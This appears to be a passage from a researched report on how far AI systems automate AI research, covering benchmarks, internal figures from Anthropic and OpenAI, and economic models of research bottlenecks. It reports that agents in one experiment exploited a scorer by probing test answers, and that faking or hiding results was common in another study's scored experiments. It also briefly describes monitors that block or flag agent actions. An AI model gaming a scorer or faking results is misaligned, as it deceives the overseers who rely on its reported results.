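Other benchmarks use pieces of real research. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published study and must reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. In PaperBench, agents must replicate AI papers from scratch. MLE-bench ranks agents against the human entrants in 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate models. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under the same time limits. Its tasks are now part of the METR collection that agents had nearly exhausted by early 2026.

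Newer tests use far longer tasks. In MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that agents can complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. After studying the companies' internal models, METR concluded that agents finish projects of this length when progress is easy to verify, but are significantly weaker when the work needs strategic judgement.

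All these tests define success for the agent. High scores are good evidence that AI can reproduce, rebuild and optimize, but give little evidence about whether it can find a question worth answering.

### Papers written by machines

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, was an early attempt to automate the whole research process. It proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. Its second version uses a tree search, trying several experiments, continuing from the promising ones and abandoning the rest. *Nature* published an account of the work in 2026.

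*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how three AI-written papers fared at a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team that had submitted it withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, went further in 2025, when the main ACL conference on language research accepted its paper. However, people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

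Acceptance is weak evidence of quality because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. A new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 such papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

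### A research problem with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes an experiment in which the company gave its agents an open problem with a numerical result to avoid the noise of peer review. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

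The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Both had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered, from 0 if it did no better than the teacher to 1 if it did as well as a student trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that learns from the teacher recovers 23% of the gap by reaching 64.6% and 97% by reaching 79.4%.

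Two of the human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. The agents proposed their own methods, ran the experiments, and shared code and findings on a common forum.

The comparison favors the agents in two ways. The human researchers were tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had much more time. Even if both researchers had worked 12 hours a day, their combined total would have been 168 hours, about a fifth of the agents' total.

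People chose the problem, built the datasets and defined the score. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Agents without one soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. But in preliminary trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they rushed into full experiments that a small test could have ruled out.

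Since the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, they also found ways to exploit the scorer. One trick was to find the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks, so they tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while the other worked only on mathematics.

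In the larger test, Wen and colleagues applied another high-scoring method, which had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they extracted the large model's preferences too crudely for the method to work. One failure does not show that such methods never transfer to large models.

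*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up in August, had more success. In its main experiment, covered earlier under training methods, agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The agent had been optimizing for that audit, so its result probably overstates how safe the model would be elsewhere. Still, it shows that an agent's work can improve a frontier model when people supply a good measure of success.

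### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing what to try next in an investigation. It searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. Various Claude models were shown the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

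Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. All the models faced the same moments, so this is fair evidence of improvement.

This result is not evidence that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The test used moments chosen because the original researcher had gone wrong, so a second, equally skilled researcher would probably win more than half the time simply by not repeating the mistake. A model with worse judgement than the researchers could therefore score 51%.

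Anthropic ran the opposite test as well, partly to check whether the judging model favoured Claude's proposals. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The two figures allow a rough estimate for a mixture of moments. If a share *g* of human choices are good ones, the model wins

0.64(1 − *g*) + 0.20*g*

of the comparisons. With *g* at 75%, that is 31%. The model wins more than half only if fewer than about a third of the researchers' choices are good, which is unlikely among people whom Anthropic hires for their judgement. Most real decisions probably lie between the two selected groups, so the estimate is crude.

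The test also begins after someone has chosen the problem. It measures whether an AI can get an investigation back on course, which is a valuable skill and a large part of daily research, but not whether it can choose which investigation to start.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test that covers much more of the process. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade what it wrote. The agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had worked on their questions for months. One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for analysing tables has become less accurate on new data.

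Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, GPUs for experiments, full web access and $3,000 to spend on model use. It could send drafts to AI reviewers and start helper agents. The graders gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the alarm paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. This surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, since 9 of 11 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

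Both agents stopped exploring early when those ideas ran into difficulty. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests with artificial data, and then argued that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had more than 100 hours left but never returned to the question.

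Feedback did not fix the main problems in either project. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a better experiment or a different approach. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also lost track of instructions, and both papers were too long for NeurIPS to consider.

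Faking or hiding results was common in the scored experiments, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had done this to make their papers look better. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data did not support them, but they were weak at deciding what to do next.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The agents had to submit a paper whether or not they had found anything, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation, and they also published the working logs for the paper that is now public.

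Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought a better set-up might have helped, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did better in finding a real dataset to work with, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days and again produced no new method. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

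METR's November update suggests that newer models still have this weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks differ from writing a paper, but they also lack a simple check for success.

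### Is research taste a barrier or a late skill?

On one reading of the evidence, research taste, the skill of choosing what to pursue and which results to trust, will remain a barrier. Reinforcement learning works best when results can be scored quickly and clearly, but it may take months or years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Labs can generate a million programming exercises with tests, but they cannot produce research programmes with known outcomes at that scale. Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data might not give AI the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer.

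Alternatively, taste may be one more skill that AI acquires late. Anthropic points out that models once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles and then became good at both. The rise from 51% to 64% on the next-step test fits this pattern. So does a change between the two Anthropic experiments. In April, agents did better when people gave them different starting directions. In August, Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting their agents with a human researcher's idea. The newer agents may need less guidance, though the August problems also had a large literature that every agent could draw on.

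AI reviewers like those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues might be used to train models' research taste. If models can recognize poor research better than they can produce good research, their verdicts could serve as a reward. But the reviewers in the study were given only papers that deserved rejection, so the study doesn't show whether they would have recognized a good one. Training against their verdicts could also teach models to get better reviews from AI without doing better research.

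Wen and colleagues question whether AI needs taste. If only the final result matters, trying many directions might work as well as choosing the right one. This depends on how much compute each trial takes. Suppose one in four of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 20 of an agent's. If testing an idea takes half a GPU-hour, the agent needs an average of 10 GPU-hours per success instead of 2, which hardly matters. If a test takes 10,000 GPU-hours, the agent needs an extra 160,000 GPU-hours per success. Taste therefore matters most in the large experiments a lab uses to decide how to build its next model.

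Anthropic replies that such decisions are only a small part of the work. In its view, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. The case that taste is a skill that models acquire late is strongest for decisions within a project, where Anthropic has tested several generations of models on the same decision points. There are no comparable measurements across generations for choosing and completing a whole project. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with stronger models and more papers, which would begin to provide them.

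## How much of the work inside AI companies does AI do now?

Benchmarks and trial projects test what agents can do when given a task, but they don't measure how often staff at AI companies hand over real work or how that work turns out. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from their own research teams. Some are simple counts, such as lines of code. Others depend on one AI model's judgement of what another has done.

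### How Anthropic rates its own work

In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which means a person was still supervising. In one of Anthropic's examples, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

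More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, which is the next level down. By subtraction, people and Claude collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the work, and AI played a smaller part in less than a tenth. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), describes how Anthropic measured how much of its model-development work AI does. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

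The index weights tasks by human working time, so its result depends heavily on whether it counts the hours the work would take without AI or the hours people still spend on it. Suppose two kinds of work each take ten hours a week without AI, and Claude takes over one of them, leaving an hour of supervision. Claude leads half the work by the first method but only one hour in 11, or 9%, by the second, because a task loses weight as AI takes it over. Under either method, 26% is not the share of staff that Claude could replace.

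The steep rise since February may be partly due to where the boundary between levels falls. For example, if a task counts as AI-led when Claude does more than 75% of the steps, and Claude's share in a quarter of all tasks rose from 60% in February to 80% in August, the index would go from zero to 25%, even though Claude's share in those tasks grew by only a third. The improvement behind such a jump is real, but it can be much smaller than the jump.

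Supervised agents can still act without a person watching every action. According to IT之家, one automated system checks what Anthropic's agents are about to do and blocks dangerous operations. In August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer.

### What a count of code can show

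By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code that are never merged.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the four years to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it doesn't reward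 staff for how many lines they produce.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. An engineer who merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024, almost all written by hand, would merge 800 now. If Claude wrote 80% of those, the remaining 160 lines would still exceed the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers are probably not writing more code by hand than they used to, and one Anthropic employee had written none for about five months. More likely, as Anthropic itself suggests, its tracing system misses some of Claude's code, and other software generates some of the remaining lines. Claude's true share is therefore probably above 80%.

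Research speeds up by much less than AI's high share of the code might suggest. If engineers did nothing but write code, and AI wrote 90% of the same code as before without taking any of their time, they would get ten times as much done. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would actually be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value.

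Some of the extra code is valuable. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it made the company's software more reliable without saving four years of an engineer's time.

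### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time had been lower than humans' total working time.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people work, but OpenAI measured the agents' running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* offers a better interpretation, that the number reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace. The days are 8-hour workdays, so the figure amounts to 24.8 hours, or about one agent running day and night for each person at work. An agent that runs all night without making progress adds as much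 to the total as one that solves a problem in that time. The measure can also understate what agents accomplish, since a capable agent may finish in one hour what takes a person several.

OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November. It sorts the measurements into inputs, process and outputs, with agent use among the inputs. By then, agents were running for an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher each day, The Rundown AI reports, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average.

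Spending grew even faster. The table shows each researcher's daily agent use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The September values were calculated from the October values and the growth rates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Agent use per day | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | About $1,500 | $2,400 |
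| Researcher at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | About $11,000 | $23,000 |

A fourfold rise in two months does not mean that agents did four times as much work. OpenAI says a shift to more expensive models may have contributed, as may changes in how the models behave and in the software around them. It had started to roll out GPT-6 Astra only days before the September report. Heavy users spend roughly ten times as much as the median researcher. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

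The amount of text generated with AI tools has risen even more steeply. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens with the company's tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold.

Experiment counts measure research more directly than token counts do. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown significantly, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

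### How often agents finish what people give them

Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The remaining tasks include some that an agent completed after a researcher corrected it.

In the six months before the September report, people stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition allows for supervision, so the announcement is compatible with how often people stepped in. But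 in October the intern still could not finish about two-thirds of its half-day to full-day tasks alone.

In the September report, OpenAI judged success with what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that looks for evidence of how each task turned out. The company grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out probably inflates the success rates, because agents do best on tasks with a clear outcome. OpenAI revised its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' success rates are not directly comparable.

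Another weakness of the trend, as OpenAI points out, is that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents always complete 80% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones. If the share of delegated tasks that are clear rises from 19% in March to 51% in October, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, matching the doubling OpenAI observed, even though the agents haven't improved.

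Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. If agents improve to 90% success on clear tasks and 30% on vague ones, but researchers grow bolder and cut the share of clear tasks from 80% to 30%, the overall success rate drops from 66% to 48%. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this distortion, but a three-hour task can be clear or vague. Testing every new model on a fixed set of tasks would separate the agents' skill from the researchers' choices, though the set would gradually stop resembling the work people do.

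Anthropic's success rate is higher. Claude Code succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks people gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The higher rate doesn't show that Claude is better than OpenAI's agents, because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they take a person, and an open-ended task may take a person only 20 minutes. Anthropic's staff also choose what to delegate, so the same distortion applies to its trend.

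OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% can't be compared, because Anthropic's index covers all of the company's research and development, while OpenAI's success rate covers only the tasks that people chose to delegate. If OpenAI's researchers delegated a third of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate would mean that agents completed about 15% of all such tasks unaided.

### Coding, troubleshooting and choosing a direction

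The companies' evidence is easier to compare for particular kinds of work. Both now have AI do a great deal of their programming, which was the largest category of agent output at OpenAI in January and has grown since. But between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, compared with 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems.

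AI can write more than 80% of one company's code and fail at three-quarters of a coding job at another partly because the two figures measure different things. If an engineer corrects Claude five times before its code is fit to merge, every merged line still counts as Claude's, whereas OpenAI's rate would count that as a task that needed help. Serving code is probably also unusually hard, because it has to be fast and work with a large existing system, while an agent that monitors a run mainly has to notice problems.

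The two accounts agree best on troubleshooting. Anthropic's example is the debugging flag that Claude tracked down in two hours. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal technical support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on a model's judgment, and it presumably means that researchers need less help from people.

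Neither company reports that AI sets the direction of research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's task list and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. Token share alone is weak evidence of how much AI influences decisions, because a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence while the code for an experiment fills many pages. But OpenAI also says that people set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals.

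There are early signs that AI is starting to contribute research ideas. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI researchers criticized the agents' research judgement, complained about "AI slop", and credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better at coming up with ideas. These accounts rely on the researchers' memories, and "helped to generate" could mean anything from making a useful suggestion to supplying the central idea.

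### Figures from an interested party

Google DeepMind and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have published comparable figures. Google DeepMind has reported individual results, such as AlphaEvolve's faster kernels, but not the overall share of its research work that AI does. The available figures therefore come from two American companies, which both chose what to measure and when to publish.

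The companies have conflicting incentives. They benefit with customers and investors if their models seem able to do research, but with regulators and the public if people seem firmly in charge. Both companies have published results that don't fit a simple success story, including Anthropic's warning about lines of code and OpenAI's 25% figure for serving code.

The figures that are hardest to dispute tend to be the least informative about research. Anyone with access to the logs could recount the lines of code, tokens and hours, but these don't measure progress. Success rates and automation levels come closer, but both companies rely on AI judges to estimate them. If a judge is always too generous by the same amount, the estimates will be too high but the trend will be roughly right. Switching to a newer, more generous judge would distort the trend as well. Having people rate a random sample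 of the same tasks would show how large these errors are.

Outside access would help more. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several independent organizations inside the company, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and have them track measures like these. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example of such access, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

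## Why does automating most tasks not speed up the whole by as much?

When AI takes over part of a job, the rest still takes as long as before. Computer engineers calculate the effect on the total time with a formula called Amdahl's law. It is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI does a share *p* of it *s* times faster. That share now takes *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup of the whole job:

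speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does nine hours of a ten-hour job ten times faster, those nine hours shrink to 54 minutes. The remaining hour is unchanged, so the job takes 1.9 hours and the speedup is about 5.3x. If AI did the nine hours instantly, the job would still take an hour, and the speedup would be 10x. For a larger speedup, AI would have to take over some of the last hour.

The formula also explains why AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. With *s* at 1.23, a 1% saving means that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time (*p*). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that some components have little room to improve. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed.

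### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice, a lab that automates most of its programming will do more programming, and engineers who no longer write code can help with something else. How much this helps depends on whether plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Well-written experiment code is of little use if nobody chose a sensible question or checked the result. Economists call tasks that limit the whole in this way weak links, a term that Charles Jones of Stanford University has applied to AI.

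In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of economic growth in which machines take over one task after another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the model to AI research. It uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. As σ rises towards 1, doing more of some tasks makes up for more of the shortage of others.

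Suppose AI can do a share *p* of the tasks in unlimited amounts, and the whole staff moves to the tasks that are left. For σ below 1, research output can then rise to at most

(1 / (1 − *p*))^(1/(1 − σ))

times what people achieve alone. The table shows this ceiling for three values of σ, the last of which Tadepalli uses to fit the model to data.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
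|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 4x | 6x |
| 90% | 10x | 100x | about 370x |
| 99% | 100x | 10,000x | about 130,000x |

The first column matches Amdahl's law. In the second, when 90% of tasks are automated, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, and the abundance of everything else raises output another tenfold. Weak links therefore do not always limit output to a small gain. But the model also assumes that anyone on the staff can do any of the remaining tasks. If the remaining task is choosing a research direction, moving a hundred engineers to it may achieve very little.

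Real AI labour is also limited by the number of chips available to run it. Suppose those chips supply three times as much labour as the lab's staff, and σ is 0.5. Output is three times what it would be without AI when AI can do half the tasks, and four times when it can do three-quarters. After that, automating more tasks brings no gain, because the same AI labour is spread over more of them. To raise output further, the lab needs AI that gets more work out of each chip.

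### Labour and experiment compute

Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out those needed for experiments. Even if AI could do every research task, the experiments would still need chips.

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function, and two of these functions give very different answers here. Let *L* be research labour and *K* experiment compute, both equal to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight. The Cobb-Douglas function multiplies them:

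output = *L*^0.5 × *K*^0.5

If compute stays fixed, each extra 1% of labour adds about 0.5% to output, however much labour there already is. A tenfold rise in labour raises output by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10), and a hundredfold rise raises it tenfold. Output can keep rising without limit as labour grows.

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function lets σ take other values. In this case σ describes how easily labour can replace compute. With σ at one half, the function becomes

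output = 1 / (0.5/*L* + 0.5/*K*)

The first extra 1% of labour again adds about 0.5% to output. But once labour has risen tenfold, another 1% adds only about 0.09%, because researchers have far more ideas than they can test. Output is by then 1.8 times its starting level, and it can never exceed 2 times. The Cobb-Douglas function is the case where σ equals 1. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1, so enough of one can stand in for the other, and complements when σ is below 1, so the scarcer one limits output.

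| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.33x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 1.8x |
| 100x | 10x | 1.98x |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 2x |

Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If labour has a weight of one third, a tenfold increase in labour raises output only 2.2x, even under Cobb-Douglas.

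*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with only a tenth as many researchers, so a vast increase in research labour could plausibly bring a large gain. But a large loss from having fewer researchers doesn't imply a large gain from adding more. With a tenth of the labour, output falls to 0.32 under Cobb-Douglas and to 0.18 with σ at one half, even though the second function predicts the smaller gain from extra researchers.

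### What the companies' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, the percentage by which compute per employee rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. They looked at how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose to buy per employee. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can replace labour, the companies should have responded by buying a lot more compute for each employee.

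The estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. A second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

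The data are not good enough to settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments used the other 90%.

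If the true ratio stayed constant, using the wrong value for it would not affect the estimates, because the method relies on changes over time. If the ratio changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially at risk, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

The first result is also less robust than it appears. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as similar in kind, but 0.89 would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes.

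Later work has not resolved the disagreement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues likewise describe the evidence on compute as mixed. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But in the table, doubling labour gives 1.41x in one case and 1.33x in the other, a difference no manager could reliably judge. Asking about ten times the labour would separate the cases better, though few managers have relevant experience.

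AI agents that do research also use chips that experiments need. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab that assigns more chips to its agents has fewer left to test their ideas, unless it buys more.

### Could better researchers manage with fewer experiments?

People who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they test fewer bad ideas and design experiments that reveal more. Karpathy's agent found 20 useful changes in 700 experiments, so perfect foresight would have cut the number of experiments by a factor of 35. The possible reduction is smaller for anyone who already chooses well. If one in four of a lab's ideas works, better choices can cut the number of experiments by a factor of four at most.

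Experiments could also become smaller. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, a lab can run 1,000 experiments with the compute it would have used for one. AI might also find improvements by reasoning alone, or turn to methods that need less compute.

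But small runs can miss what matters in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that better pretraining algorithms have brought gains of about 2.5x a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5x at small scale. The Transformer brings large gains at high compute and relatively small ones at low compute, so a lab that tested only tiny models might have underrated it. Small runs can also make an idea look better than it is, as with the AI-designed form of linear attention whose advantages mostly shrank in a larger model.

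Better algorithms don't remove the problem by themselves either. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for the final training run. The lab can use that saving to train a more advanced model, and testing ideas for that model then takes as much compute as before. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, even being able to learn from runs a thousand times smaller doesn't change whether compute becomes a bottleneck, as long as that factor stays the same. AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller runs.

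The difficulty may be smaller than the field's history suggests, because labs have had more compute every year and so had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find different improvements. Nobody has tested this on a frontier model.

The reply is convincing for kernels, which engineers can time in seconds, and for some post-training methods. For new architectures and pretraining methods, the evidence favours the sceptics, because labs still need large runs to find out which gains hold at scale.

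### Review and attention

Human review is another limit, because people still check much of what AI produces. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Suppose engineers spent a quarter of their time on review before AI. Reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take twice their working week. They would have to read faster, read less of the code, or leave some of the review to AI.

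Anthropic has partly automated code review. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can be merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third of them is a real improvement. But the test doesn't show whether Claude would also catch the bugs that human reviewers usually stop, which the company would need to know before removing them from the process.

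The same problem extends well beyond code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. It concludes that human attention is now the bottleneck for what the agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

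*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's figures for particular departments. These figures are based on an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

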